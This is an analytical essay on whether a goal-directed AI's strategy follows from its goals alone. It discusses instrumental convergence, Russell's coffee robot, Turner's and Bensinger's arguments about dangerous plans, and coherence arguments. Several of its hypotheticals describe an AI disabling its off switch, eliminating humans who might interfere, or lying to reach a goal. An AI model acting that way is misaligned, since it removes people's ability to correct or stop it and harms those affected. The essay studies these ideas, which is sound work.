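# Whether a goal-directed AI's strategy depends only on its goals, and what that implies for its reasoning about other agents

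## The claim and the terms it uses

In computer science, an agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and picks actions that serve some goal. Arguments about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often start with an agent's goal and infer what the agent will do, including to people who could stop it. In the best-known example, from Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016), Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a robot whose only directive is to fetch coffee. Nobody has given the robot the goal of surviving, but it still has a reason to disable its own off switch, because it can't fetch coffee if someone switches it off.

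Russell gave a stricter version in a 2019 online argument with other AI researchers, *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. He used a Markov decision process, a model in which an agent moves from state to state, choosing an action and collecting rewards in each, while fixed probabilities determine whatever the agent does not choose. The robot is rewarded only for fetching the coffee. A human in the model has some probability, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The robot's best policy is to press the button. Suppose the human would otherwise interfere one time in a hundred, and nothing else can go wrong. Pressing the button then raises the chance of coffee from 99 per cent to 100, and the objective contains nothing to weigh against that gain.

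In Russell's example, the robot's strategy depends on more than its goal. Russell also assumed a human with some probability of interfering, a button that works without penalty, and a robot able to find the best policy.

### Goals, beliefs and strategies

A *final goal* is something an agent values for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because doing so helps achieve a final goal. The robot's final goal is coffee. Staying switched on is an instrumental goal, which matters only as long as it helps the robot get the coffee. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, argued against Russell in the same debate that once the coffee has arrived, the robot no longer has an interest in preserving itself, and you can turn it off.

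Deciding whether a machine has goals at all is harder than it seems from these definitions. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, the philosopher Stuart Armstrong uses a test he admits is informal: an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A machine that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances presumably has that as one of its goals.

A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. For the coffee robot, it could simply be 1 if the coffee arrives and 0 if it does not. The numbers become useful when goals compete. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, gives the example of a chess machine that should also play checkers and so needs a way to weigh one game against the other.

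An agent's *beliefs* are the probabilities it assigns to the ways the world might be and to the possible results of each action. Its *options* are the actions available to it. A *strategy*, or policy, is a rule that specifies what the agent does in every situation it may meet. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defines this precisely using a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events. At each choice point in the tree, a strategy specifies either an action or a probability for each available action. A single strategy can produce behaviour that looks quite different from one situation to another, as with "Block anyone who reaches for the switch, otherwise walk to the kitchen."

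An agent's *decision rule* turns its goals, beliefs and options into a choice. Most of this literature assumes that agents maximise expected utility, which means picking the option with the highest utility on average, given the agent's beliefs. Tarsney calls this "undeniably a substantive assumption" and treats it as a claim about how to choose means rationally, compatible with any ranking of outcomes. A robot that wants only coffee could follow a different rule, such as taking the first plan with a decent chance of success.

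### When someone else is choosing too

Russell's model represents the human as a fixed probability. In the debate, the neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that people respond to what a robot does. He argued that a robot that attacks humans runs a considerable risk that they will retaliate, or that they will have built well-armed robots to protect themselves. Russell replied that he had only described what was optimal in his model, and that Zador was changing the problem. I think both were right, but about different problems. Zador's belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

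In a small game with invented numbers, a robot and its owner choose at the same time. The robot can leave its off switch alone or disable it, and the owner can check on the robot or stay away. An owner who checks and finds the switch disabled usually unplugs the robot. The first number in each cell is the robot's payoff, which is how many times in ten the coffee arrives. The second is the owner's payoff, measured on a separate scale.

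| | Owner checks | Owner stays away |
|---|---|---|
| Robot leaves the switch alone | 8, 8 | 9, 7 |
| Robot disables the switch | 1, 4 | 10, 1 |

A *best response* is the strategy that does best for an agent, given what the others do. The robot's best response is to leave the switch alone if the owner checks (8 rather than 1) and to disable it if the owner stays away (10 rather than 9). A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each agent, in which each is a best response to the rest. This game has exactly one, in the top left cell, where the owner checks and the robot leaves the switch alone. Whatever the robot does, the owner does better by checking, and the robot then does better by leaving the switch alone.

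The robot cannot work out what to do from its own payoffs alone. It also needs to know the owner's payoffs and have some reason to think the owner will act on them or, failing that, an estimate of how likely a check is. A robot leaves the switch alone if it thinks the chance of a check is above one in eight and disables it if it thinks the chance is lower, so two robots with the same goal of getting coffee can act differently.

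### Where the claim comes from

Steve Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that AI systems with harmless goals can still do harm. He described several "drives", or tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them: to improve oneself, to protect one's utility function, to avoid destruction, and to acquire resources. *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (Omohundro 2016) summarizes each drive. In his example, a machine that aims to play good chess ought to acquire extra resources if they would improve its game. This conclusion depends on a fact about the world as well as a goal, and an agent ignorant of that fact would have no reason to act. Omohundro allows exceptions, such as a machine whose goal is to turn itself off, but thinks they are irrelevant to most real systems.

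In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defended two theses. The *orthogonality thesis* holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. Armstrong concedes that this is false if taken literally, because an agent that wants to be much less efficient will not stay intelligent for long. The *instrumental convergence thesis* holds that many different final goals give reason to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as self-preservation, better technology and more resources. Researchers have since tried to prove versions of this second thesis. Bostrom also partly answers LeCun's point about the robot that has finished its errand. An agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips and maximises expected utility could keep gathering resources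 after the last one to recount the paperclips, as long as recounting didn't mean giving up anything it cared about.

Neither thesis is that goals determine strategy. Convergence is useful for nearly the opposite purpose, predicting something about a strategy without knowing the goal. Another argument from Omohundro's talk leads towards the stronger idea. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its resources, and competitors can make money from this. A system able to rewrite itself would look for all such flaws and remove them, unless doing so would take too many resources. In the limit, he argues, it behaves as a rational economic agent. Suppose that all very capable agents do end up with the same decision rule, and that their intelligence gives them much the same accurate beliefs. Then two of them in the same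 position could differ in little except their goals.

Bostrom himself doubts that agents have any strong general reason to remove every inconsistency from their beliefs. An agent that never expects to meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit those inconsistencies loses little by keeping them, and saves the effort of removing them. Tarsney is sceptical of the argument that optimisation eliminates agents that do not maximise expected utility. If they are right, high intelligence alone does not guarantee that agents share a decision rule, and any argument that assumes a shared rule needs separate support for that assumption.

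### Two meanings and a second question

People who say that an AI will act "only on its goals" may mean that nothing else moves it. Russell said in the debate that his robot has "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully", and so no hatred and no survival instinct. *Instrumental convergence*, an article in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses plane tickets as an analogy. Passengers buy tickets because they want to go somewhere, so the fact that everyone on an aeroplane has bought one doesn't show that they all enjoy buying tickets. On this view, a machine would likewise protect itself because that serves its goal, and would need no separate urge to do so.

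The same reasoning applies to kinder motives. Bostrom notes that a member of an intelligent social species might show loyalty to its group or resent free-riders, whereas an artificial mind need not care about such things. In *Will AI treat us as its “parents”?*, on the website of their 2025 book, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares extend the point to gratitude. They argue that care for parents is rare among animals and depends on details of evolutionary history that AI does not share; a machine could understand exactly what people mean by filial duty and care about something quite different. Malice, gratitude and conscience therefore affect what an agent does only if they are among its goals. An agent without gratitude or conscience behaves well only while doing so serves its goals, and Armstrong expects an AI skilled in cooperation to stop cooperating once that no longer serves its purpose.

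This doesn't imply that machines must lack a conscience. LeCun told Russell that designers would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to leave safeguard terms out of the objective, and Russell doubted that anyone could write the right objective in advance. They disagreed about how well people can specify an objective, but both thought restraint had to come from the objective or, in Russell's case, from the machine's uncertainty about it. Francesca Rossi, another participant in the debate, spoke instead of guidelines and priorities that would constrain the robot's freedom, and such rules are less obviously goals.

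People may also mean that an agent's goals alone determine what it does. One can accept the first idea and reject this one. Two chess programs may both aim only to win and still play different moves, because one searches further ahead. According to Arbital, two very powerful engines are more likely to solve a given problem in the same way than two weak ones, whose individual quirks show in their solutions. A strategy can also be fully determined without being predictable. To predict a strong chess program's exact moves, you would have to play as well as it does, even if its goal and everything else about it completely determined those moves.

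The claim that goals determine strategy has two versions. The *strict claim* is that an agent's goals alone determine its strategy. Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom puts it that way, and it is fairer to treat it as something their arguments suggest than as a position either holds. The *conditional claim* is that goals determine an agent's strategy once its beliefs, options, decision rule and computing power are held constant, except that an agent with two equally good options may take either.

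A counterexample to the strict claim needs two agents with the same goal and different strategies. A change in one agent's behaviour is not enough. Bostrom imagines a machine that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. It cooperates with people while cooperation yields more digits, and turns on them as soon as it expects destroying them to yield more. Its behaviour changes, but it follows the same strategy throughout. The two robots on either side of the one-in-eight line meet the condition. A defender of the strict claim would have to say that one of them has the probability wrong, and that sufficiently intelligent agents would agree on it.

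The robots also raise a second question, which is how much of an agent's reasoning about other agents' responses follows from its objective alone. An instruction to fetch coffee does not mention people. It gives the robot a reason to find out who might reach for the switch, because they could stop it from getting the coffee, but it contains no information about what those people will do. Russell set the probability of human interference in his model by hand. Tarsney's decision trees likewise treat everything the agent does not choose as a chance event with a probability set beforehand.

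Russell's proposed remedy depends on the same kind of outside information. In his *Scientific American* article, he recommends building a robot whose purpose is to realise human values but which is unsure what those values are. Such a robot has a reason to keep its off switch working, because it understands that a human will press the switch to stop it from doing something contrary to those values. The conclusion depends on that premise about why people press the switch, since a robot convinced that its owner presses it at random would learn nothing from the press and would lose that reason. Reasoning about the other party is harder when it is as capable as the agent itself. Bostrom warns that the possible presence of other powerful agents complicates the convergent reasons he lists, through strategic considerations "that we do not currently fully comprehend", and that these may be important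 qualifications to his examples.

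## What fixes an agent's choice besides its goal

Two robots that both want coffee can treat an off switch differently because they disagree about how likely a check is. Beliefs are one of several things that can vary while a goal stays the same, and the standard formula for rational choice makes it easy to list the others. An agent that maximises expected utility gives each available action *a* a score:

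EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

The agent then takes the action with the highest score. U(*o*) is the utility of an outcome *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability the agent assigns to *o* if it takes action *a*, and Σ means adding up the products for every possible outcome.

In the expected-utility formula, the goal appears only as U. The probabilities come from the agent's beliefs, and its options determine which actions it scores. Choosing the action with the highest average utility is a decision rule, and an agent could use another. The formula leaves out the computation an agent spends on finding its options, predicting their results and comparing them. It also doesn't specify what "if it takes the action" means. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about this, and the disagreement matters most when other agents try to predict the choice.

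In his 2012 book chapter *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good*, Omohundro gives a version for agents that act many times. The utility function scores whole sequences of sensations, and a separate distribution gives the probability of each sequence given the agent's actions. Omohundro calls this separation of goals from the model of the world a key aspect of rational agents. Two agents can therefore share a utility function and have quite different models.

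Finding the best action exactly takes a great deal of computation. Omohundro estimates that the straightforward calculation takes around N × Sᴺ × Aᴺ operations for an agent with S possible sensations and A possible actions that plans N steps ahead. With ten of each, that is 10²¹ operations. Real agents have to approximate, and the best approximation depends on how much computation they have, so agents with the same goal can behave differently. Omohundro imagines a designer with one fixed utility function who has to choose among machines of limited power. With hardly any computation, the best available machine repeats one action whatever it senses. With a little more, it looks up a stored response to each sensation. As computation increases further, it starts to learn, and eventually it builds a model of its surroundings and plans with it.

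Omohundro's chapter excludes some systems as "perverse", including agents that are sure of the wrong physics, because their behaviour is hard to predict and engineers have no use for them. That is reasonable if the aim is to understand practical technology. But an agent that is sure of the wrong physics can have an ordinary goal, so excluding it is an assumption about what agents believe.

### Ten parcels and a bridge

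Suppose an agent cares only about how many parcels it delivers. If it takes the short road, which crosses a bridge, it delivers 10 parcels if the bridge is open and none if it's shut. If it takes the long road, it always delivers 6. If the agent thinks the bridge is open with probability *p*, it expects to deliver 10*p* parcels by the short road, so it takes the short road when *p* is above 0.6 and the long road when *p* is below that. At exactly 0.6, it may take either.

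A more cautious agent might compare only the worst outcome of each road. It might deliver nothing by the short road, so it takes the long road whenever *p* is below 1. Even when *p* is 0.99, it takes the long road and delivers 6 parcels, although it would deliver 9.9 on average by the short road.

Perhaps the cautious agent just has a different goal. This idea has some merit, because "more parcels are better" only ranks the outcomes, while a utility function also specifies how much better 10 parcels are than 6. If utility is the square root of the number of parcels, so that each extra parcel matters less than the one before, the agent switches roads at a probability of about 0.77 instead of 0.6. Two agents that would both say they care only about parcels could then choose different roads at a probability of 0.7 because their utility functions differ.

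No utility function reproduces the worst-case rule, though. An agent that maximises expected utility switches to the short road at a probability of

(U(6) − U(0)) / (U(10) − U(0)),

and as long as it prefers ten parcels to six, and six to none, this number is less than 1. However much it dislikes empty-handed days, it will take the short road once it is sure enough that the bridge is open. The agent that guards against the worst case never will, short of certainty, so it really does have a different decision rule.

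Now suppose the agent can turn round at the bridge. It can drive there and, if the bridge is shut, go back to the long road, though it will then have time to deliver only 5 parcels. This plan delivers 5 + 5*p* parcels on average, which beats the short road whenever *p* is below 1 and the long road whenever *p* is above 0.2. An agent that compares only fixed routes will miss this plan, because it depends on what the agent finds at the bridge.

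| Chance of an open bridge | Plans the agent considers | Decision rule | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Short, long | Best average | Long road (6 against 5) |
| 0.7 | Short, long | Best average | Short road (7 against 6) |
| 0.7 | Short, long | Best worst case | Long road (6 against 0) |
| 0.7 | Short, long, turn back if shut | Best average | Turn back if shut (8.5) |

All four agents want as many parcels delivered as possible, and every parcel counts the same for each of them.

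Even agents that reason perfectly can disagree on the probability if they have different evidence. Suppose two such agents both start with a probability of 0.5 that the bridge is open, and one then hears a radio report, correct four times in five, that it is. That agent now puts the probability at 0.8 and takes the short road, while the other takes the long one. This doesn't refute the strict claim, because a strategy covers every situation an agent may meet. Both agents could be following the rule "take the short road if the radio says the bridge is open, otherwise take the long one."

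A real counterexample needs two agents that would act differently on the same evidence. If the radio is silent, an agent that started with a probability of 0.7 takes the short road and one that started with 0.5 takes the long road. Defending the strict claim would require showing that intelligence forces every agent to start with the same probabilities. Omohundro mentions a candidate for these starting probabilities, the Solomonoff prior, which, roughly speaking, gives more weight to hypotheses that a short computer program can express. No computer can calculate it, so real agents would have to approximate it and could do so in different ways. Even with the same probabilities, agents could use different decision rules or consider different plans.

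The strict claim is therefore false, but the conditional claim holds. Except in ties, two agents with the same utilities, probabilities, options and decision rule choose the same road. Equal computing power is not quite enough to guarantee this. If each agent can examine only two of the three plans, they might examine different pairs, so they also need to search in the same order. It makes sense to count that order as part of the decision rule. With so much held constant, the claim is close to a truism, though it still excludes any spite or kindness that isn't part of the goal or the rule.

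### Most goals and most plans

Alex Turner, who wrote his doctorate on instrumental convergence, makes a related argument in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. The world limits what any plan can achieve, he argues, but which plan an AI chooses depends on its "psychology", meaning anything that affects how it computes its next action, including its goals, heuristics and optimisation algorithms. He imagines standing in a long hallway with a one-way door at each end, one leading to apples and the other to bananas. With only a few minutes, nobody can eat both, whatever they want and however they think, but the hallway doesn't determine which door a person will choose.

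To predict that an AI will do something dangerous, Turner argues, you have to assume a plan-generating function *f*, which takes the set of possible plans and returns the one the AI selects. People who say that the danger lies in the task itself are, in his view, tacitly assuming this one:

*f*(Plans) = argmax SuccessProbability(*p*), for *p* in Plans

Here argmax selects the plan *p* with the highest probability of success. An AI could instead use a function that first discards unsafe plans and then picks the remaining plan most likely to succeed. It would succeed less often, and Turner calls the drop in success probability the *alignment tax*. For the coffee robot that could go from 99 per cent to 100 by switching off the human, the tax is one percentage point. The size of the tax is a fact about the world, but whether the robot accepts the lower chance of success depends on which function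 it uses.

If no safe plan can succeed, Turner agrees that the danger comes from the task, and gives torturing everyone forever as an example. If safe plans are easy to find, he says the danger comes purely from the AI's psychology. If the best safe plan and the best dangerous one are equally likely to succeed, the tax is zero and the pure maximiser may take either. The conditional claim's exception for ties therefore covers the most important choice here, which is whether to act safely or dangerously.

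Turner was answering Zack M. Davis, whom he quotes at the top of *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. Davis had called instrumental convergence "a fact about reality (about the space of possible plans), not AI psychology". Rob Bensinger had argued this at more length in *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, published in 2023 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. Bensinger asks readers to imagine drawing a plan at random, weighted by length, from all the writable plans that would achieve some superhumanly ambitious feat, such as inventing fast-running emulations of the human brain. He thinks that pressing a button to carry out the plan would very probably kill everyone.

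Bensinger gives three reasons. First, a plan that achieves something so hard usually involves gaining enough knowledge and capability to do many other dangerous things. Second, such a plan is more likely to work if it includes steps to gather resources and remove threats. Third, human bodies and the food, water and air they need are resources, and people are potential threats because they could build a rival AI. He allows that some successful plans are harmless, but says the vast majority are not.

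Turner points out that instrumental convergence is a claim about most *goals*, while Bensinger's claim is about most of the *plans* that succeed at something hard. Suppose that 1,000 plans would achieve a hard goal and 990 of them are dangerous. A plan drawn uniformly at random is dangerous 99% of the time. But an AI that reliably recognises danger and keeps looking until it finds a safe plan will choose one of the other ten.

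If the proportions are reversed, so that 990 of the plans are harmless, a plan drawn at random is almost always safe. But if the ten dangerous plans involve seizing so many resources that they have the best chance of success whatever the AI wants, an AI that maximises its chance of success is dangerous with almost any goal. Neither the claim about random plans nor the claim about goals implies the other. Turner holds that the claim about goals also depends on psychology, because his own theorems on power-seeking assume something about how agents choose, such as that they follow optimal policies or accept any outcome that is good enough.

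Weighting plans by length doesn't avoid the problem. In the earlier case with 990 dangerous plans, imagine that each extra binary digit halves a plan's chance of being drawn. If the dangerous plans are all ten digits longer than the safe ones, the chance of drawing a dangerous one falls from 99 per cent to about 9. If the safe plans are longer, perhaps because they include precautions, that chance rises to almost 100 per cent. The set of successful plans is the same in every case, so Turner is right that a distribution over plans is already an assumption about how an AI comes up with them.

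Bensinger defends the comparison with random plans by arguing that machine learning is on course to produce systems that resemble randomly drawn plans more than the plans of a civilisation of human geniuses. He concedes in a note that neither is a particularly good approximation. He says people trust everyday plans because the plans are weak or come from human brains, whereas AI systems won't stay weak and lack what human minds have in common. He doesn't think training on human text changes this, because a system can model people very well without being like them. This is a good reason not to assume that a machine will have human restraint, but it concerns what training produces, which is psychology in Turner's terms.

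The best defence of the plan-space view comes from a commenter on Turner's post, who used the analogy of two equal containers of gas with a sliding door between them. Very few arrangements of the particles put more than 55 per cent of them on one side. This is a good first explanation of why you won't manage to shut the door with more than 55 per cent on the left, even though a device that tracked the particles and worked the door fast enough could do it. Similarly, the scarcity of safe plans might explain why an actual AI project goes wrong, even if someone could in principle build an AI that picks a safe one. The commenter took no view on whether AI is like the gas, but asked for better arguments than the mere possibility of an exception.

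The gas explanation works because whoever shuts the door does so without regard to where the particles are. AI developers do look at how their systems behave and try to train dangerous behaviour out of them, so the comparison holds only to the extent that they fail. Turner himself considers one version of the worry a valid conjecture, namely that optimising hard for success may by default produce a psychology that selects dangerous plans, largely because so many plans are unsafe. Bensinger could accept that without becoming any less worried. Their remaining disagreement is about what training does, and counting plans won't settle it.

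In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) finds a similar gap in Bostrom's statement of the thesis. Bostrom goes from claiming that certain things would help an agent reach its goals, whatever they are, to claiming that many agents are likely to pursue those things. Thorstad replies that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. These concerns all belong in his utility function, if he has one, so the example doesn't count against the conditional claim. But it does show that predicting someone's behaviour from only one of their goals is risky. Anyone arguing that an AI would disempower humanity to gain power has to show that nothing else the AI values would be enough to stop it.

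Thorstad also asked GPT-4o, a language model that OpenAI released in 2024, to suppose that it was superintelligent and that its only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. He asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It said no, citing the harm to people. This is weak evidence that language models don't pursue a badly stated goal as literally as a pure success maximiser would, because what a chatbot says about an imaginary case may differ from what an AI agent does with real tools and a task to finish.

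### What a competent agent has to know

Competence limits how much an agent's beliefs can vary, however. A delivery agent that is badly wrong about bridges will deliver fewer parcels, so an agent that does well at a wide range of tasks must be right about many things. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a formal version of this claim in *General agents contain world models*.

Their agent lives in a world with a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action leads from one state to another with fixed probabilities, and every state is reachable from every other. The agent always sees which state it is in and acts the same way in the same circumstances. Each goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as "get to the kitchen eventually, then turn on the dishwasher in the next step", or a choice between several such sequences. A goal's *depth* is the length of its longest sequence.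 The agent must achieve every goal up to some depth *n* at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible agent would, where δ is its failure rate.

The theorem is that anyone who can see how such an agent responds to different goals can work out the world's transition probabilities, meaning the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Richens and colleagues call any close enough approximation of these probabilities a *world model*.

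The bridge example shows how the proof works. Suppose the bridge is open with the same probability *p* on every trip, regardless of what happened on earlier trips. The agent's task is to make 100 trips and *either* find the bridge open at most *r* times *or* find it open more than *r* times. Its first move commits it to one of these results. The agent can't influence the bridge, so it can only choose the likelier result. If *p* is 0.6, a perfect agent chooses "more than *r*" for every *r* up to 59, and "at most *r*" from 60 upwards. Someone who repeats the task with different values of *r* can tell from where the agent switches that *p* is about 0.6, without asking it for a probability. A single choice between the short road and the long road would show only whether the agent's estimate is above or below 0.6.

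An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the estimate is less exact. For a true probability *P*, the error is at most

√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If an agent does at least 90 per cent as well as possible on goals up to a depth of 101, its model's estimate of a probability of 0.6 is off by at most 0.07. At a depth of 10,001, the error is at most 0.007. Even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if the goals it can handle are deep enough.

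The bound is less informative for rare events. With a depth of 101 and the same failure rate, the bound for a probability of one in a hundred, the chance that a human would interfere with the coffee robot, is about 0.015, which is larger than the probability itself. So even if a robot were this competent across a huge range of tasks, the theorem would not guarantee that it had learned that anyone ever interferes.

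Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the next step doesn't need a world model. It only needs to know which action is most likely to reach the desired state, not how likely that action is to succeed. They tested their procedure on a small artificial world with 20 states and five actions, training agents on longer and longer records of random behaviour. Every agent failed completely at some goals and so broke the theorem's conditions. The procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

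The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information, but not that the agent uses it to plan or knows anything in a richer sense. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the result to agents that act partly at random, if their failure rate is below one half, and to worlds that the agent can't fully see. He also shows that, for agents that don't randomise, goals offering a choice between just two sequences are enough. But he notes that these results depend on the goals being about the real state of the world. If the goals are about what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the world behind its observations. For example, an agent whose goal is to see the word "delivered" on a screen may not need to learn whether any parcels arrive.

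The way the procedure works suggests that the strict claim fails even for very capable agents. It recovers the probabilities from an agent's policy only because competent agents with the same goals behave differently in different worlds. In a town where the bridge is open 30 per cent of the time, the agent changes its bet at around 30 instead of 60. If goals alone fixed the policy, we couldn't learn anything about the bridge by studying the policy. Richens and colleagues describe their result as the missing member of a set of three. Planning works out a policy from a goal and a world model, *inverse reinforcement learning* works out a goal from a policy and a world model, and their procedure works out a world model from a policy and a set of goals.

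Competence, then, narrows the range of beliefs an agent can have, but those beliefs come from its experience or its builders and can't be derived from its goal. Consistency narrows them much less. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility for some set of probabilities, but those probabilities can be wildly wrong. Richens and colleagues note that if an agent does well only by the standards of its own world model, their procedure will recover that model, whether or not it is true. An agent that is sure of the wrong physics can be perfectly consistent, but it can't succeed at a wide range of long tasks that depend on physics.

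The theorem also assumes that the world's probabilities never change, which makes it less useful for beliefs about other agents. For example, an owner might learn from experience to check the off switch more often. This would violate the assumption unless the model's states recorded everything she had learned.

Richens and colleagues show that an agent can be optimal for every goal in its world without knowing which of two simultaneous events causes the other, so two optimal agents can disagree about it. Suppose a warning lamp lights up at the moment the bridge closes. One delivery agent believes that closing the bridge turns on the lamp, and another believes that the lamp closes the bridge. As long as nobody interferes, they make the same predictions and deliver the same number of parcels. If someone smashes the lamp, the agent that believes the lamp closes the bridge will expect the bridge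 to stay open and take the short road every day, while the other will go back to estimating the odds that the bridge is closed.

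## Whether rules and inhibitions count as goals

Suppose two delivery agents both want as many parcels delivered as possible. They have the same beliefs about the town and the same plans to choose from. At one address, the receptionist only lets couriers upstairs if the customer is expecting them, and this customer isn't. The first agent tells the receptionist that the customer is expecting a courier, and delivers the parcel. The second agent won't lie, so it leaves without delivering the parcel.

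It isn't obvious whether the two agents' goals differ. Perhaps the second agent has a more complicated goal, to deliver parcels without lying. In that case the pair is consistent with the conditional claim, because the agents have different goals. Or perhaps both have the same goal and the second also has a *side constraint*, a rule that an agent keeps even when breaking it would serve its goal. In that case the pair looks like a counterexample to the claim.

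Refusing to lie is different from wanting lies to be rare. If one lie to the receptionist would stop two other couriers from lying to her, an agent that wanted lies to be rare would tell it, while an agent with a rule against lying would not.

A rule against lying is also different from a strong dislike of lying. Imagine a third agent that scores one point for each parcel it delivers and loses 11 points for each lie. On an ordinary day, with ten parcels to deliver, it never lies, and an observer couldn't distinguish it from the agent with the rule. On a day when a single lie would deliver 40 parcels, it lies. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treats an AI's inhibitions in roughly this way, as a term in its calculation.

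### A utility function for any behaviour

It is easy to write honesty into a utility function. The trouble is that the same method works for any behaviour at all. Call everything that happens from beginning to end, including the agent's own actions, a *history*. Then give the agent this utility function:

U(*h*) = 1 if *h* is the history the agent in fact produces, and 0 otherwise.

Whatever the agent does, it maximises U. If chance also affects what happens, U can give 1 to every history in which the agent acts as its strategy prescribes. The honest courier, the lying courier and a rock all maximise functions of this kind. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives another example, a creature that only twitches.

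The method can explain behaviour that looks like a mistake. In *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, Bales (2023) describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. The agent seems to have wasted three pence, but it may have valued a banana more than an apple at the first trade, a carrot more than a banana at the second, and an apple more than a carrot at the third. With those utilities, it made the best choice each time.

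This creates a dilemma for the conditional claim. If a goal can be any preference about whole histories, the claim is true of everything but predicts nothing, because we have to know what an agent does before we can write down its goal. If a goal can only be about outcomes, such as how many parcels have arrived by evening, the claim makes predictions, but it is false of the two couriers at the reception desk, who act differently despite having the same goal and beliefs.

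One solution is to move the constraint into the decision rule, as in Alex Turner's plan-generating function, which discards unsafe plans before choosing the one most likely to succeed. The conditional claim still holds, because the couriers no longer share a decision rule. But anyone who wants to predict what an AI will do then has to know its rules as well as its goal.

Other goals besides honesty also depend on a sequence of events rather than on the state of the world at one moment. Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, gives the example of wanting to write a book so timeless that at least one person reads it every year for a thousand years. The world need not contain evidence of success at any single moment, because the records may have disappeared or somebody may have forged them. He also cites an example from Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher,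 in which a person wants to play a great song in its entirety. That person would not be satisfied to play the last note while falsely believing that they had played the rest.

Ngo thinks that people who follow moral rules, or who try to act virtuously, are better described as caring about histories than about states of the world, and that almost everyone does this to some extent. A courier that cared only about the state of the world at the end of the day could lie to the receptionist and then delete its memory of the lie, but this would not satisfy a courier that cared about being honest. Habits cause the same difficulty, because a courier that always takes yesterday's road, even after learning that another is faster, is acting on the past rather than on the consequences of its choice.

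### The argument from exploitation

The dilemma would matter less if every highly capable agent had to be a maximiser of outcomes. Omohundro's agent that wastes its resources travelling in circles is the beginning of an argument that capable agents will at least maximise expected utility, and Eliezer Yudkowsky developed it further. People call it the *coherence argument*. Bales, a philosopher at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, sets out a simple version with three premises:

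- An agent that breaks any of four axioms will accept some series of trades that leaves it with a guaranteed loss.
- Highly capable AI systems will not be exploitable in this way.
- Knowing that an AI acts as if it maximises expected utility helps us predict what it will do.

The axioms are about *prospects*, which are sets of possible outcomes with a probability for each. As with Savage's axioms, an agent whose preferences satisfy all four axioms acts as if it were maximising expected utility. The first two premises therefore imply that highly capable systems will act this way. The conclusion is useful only if the third premise also holds.

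| Axiom | What it requires | Does breaking it expose an agent to a guaranteed loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them | Disputed |
| Transitivity | If A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C | Yes |
| Independence | If the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A to the same chance of B, when the alternative is C in both cases | Yes |
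| Continuity | If the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse | No known argument |

Bales's main objection to the first premise is that nobody has produced an exploitation argument for continuity. The closest argument shows that certain agents will pay a fixed price to avoid a bad result, however unlikely it is. They would pay a penny to remove a one per cent risk, and the same to remove a one-in-a-billion risk. Paying may be unwise, but it isn't a guaranteed loss, because the bad result might have happened.

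An absolute priority on honesty also violates continuity. Suppose a courier prefers delivering ten parcels without a lie to delivering six without a lie, and prefers either to delivering any number with a lie. It will choose six honest deliveries for certain over a gamble that almost always gives ten honest deliveries but carries a tiny risk of a lie. Continuity requires the gamble to be better once the risk is small enough, but for this courier it never is. The courier can still satisfy the other three axioms. It may turn down many parcels to avoid tiny risks, but no trader can exploit its honesty to leave it with a guaranteed loss.

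The philosopher Elliott Thornley has objected to the case for completeness. Suppose a courier can't rank a round in the north of the city against a round in the south. The courier isn't indifferent between them, because adding one parcel to the northern round doesn't make the courier prefer it to the southern one. A trader might offer to swap the northern round with the extra parcel for the southern round, and then the southern round for the northern one without the extra parcel. The courier has no objection to either swap, so it could accept both and end up a parcel short, but it can avoid this by never accepting anything worse than something it has already given up.

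Thornley concludes that no exploitation argument for completeness works for advanced AI. Bales suspects that one succeeds if preferences are simply dispositions to choose, though he leaves the matter open. The exploitation arguments for transitivity and independence survive both objections. Bales also notes that mathematicians have models of agents that don't require continuity, and others that require neither continuity nor completeness.

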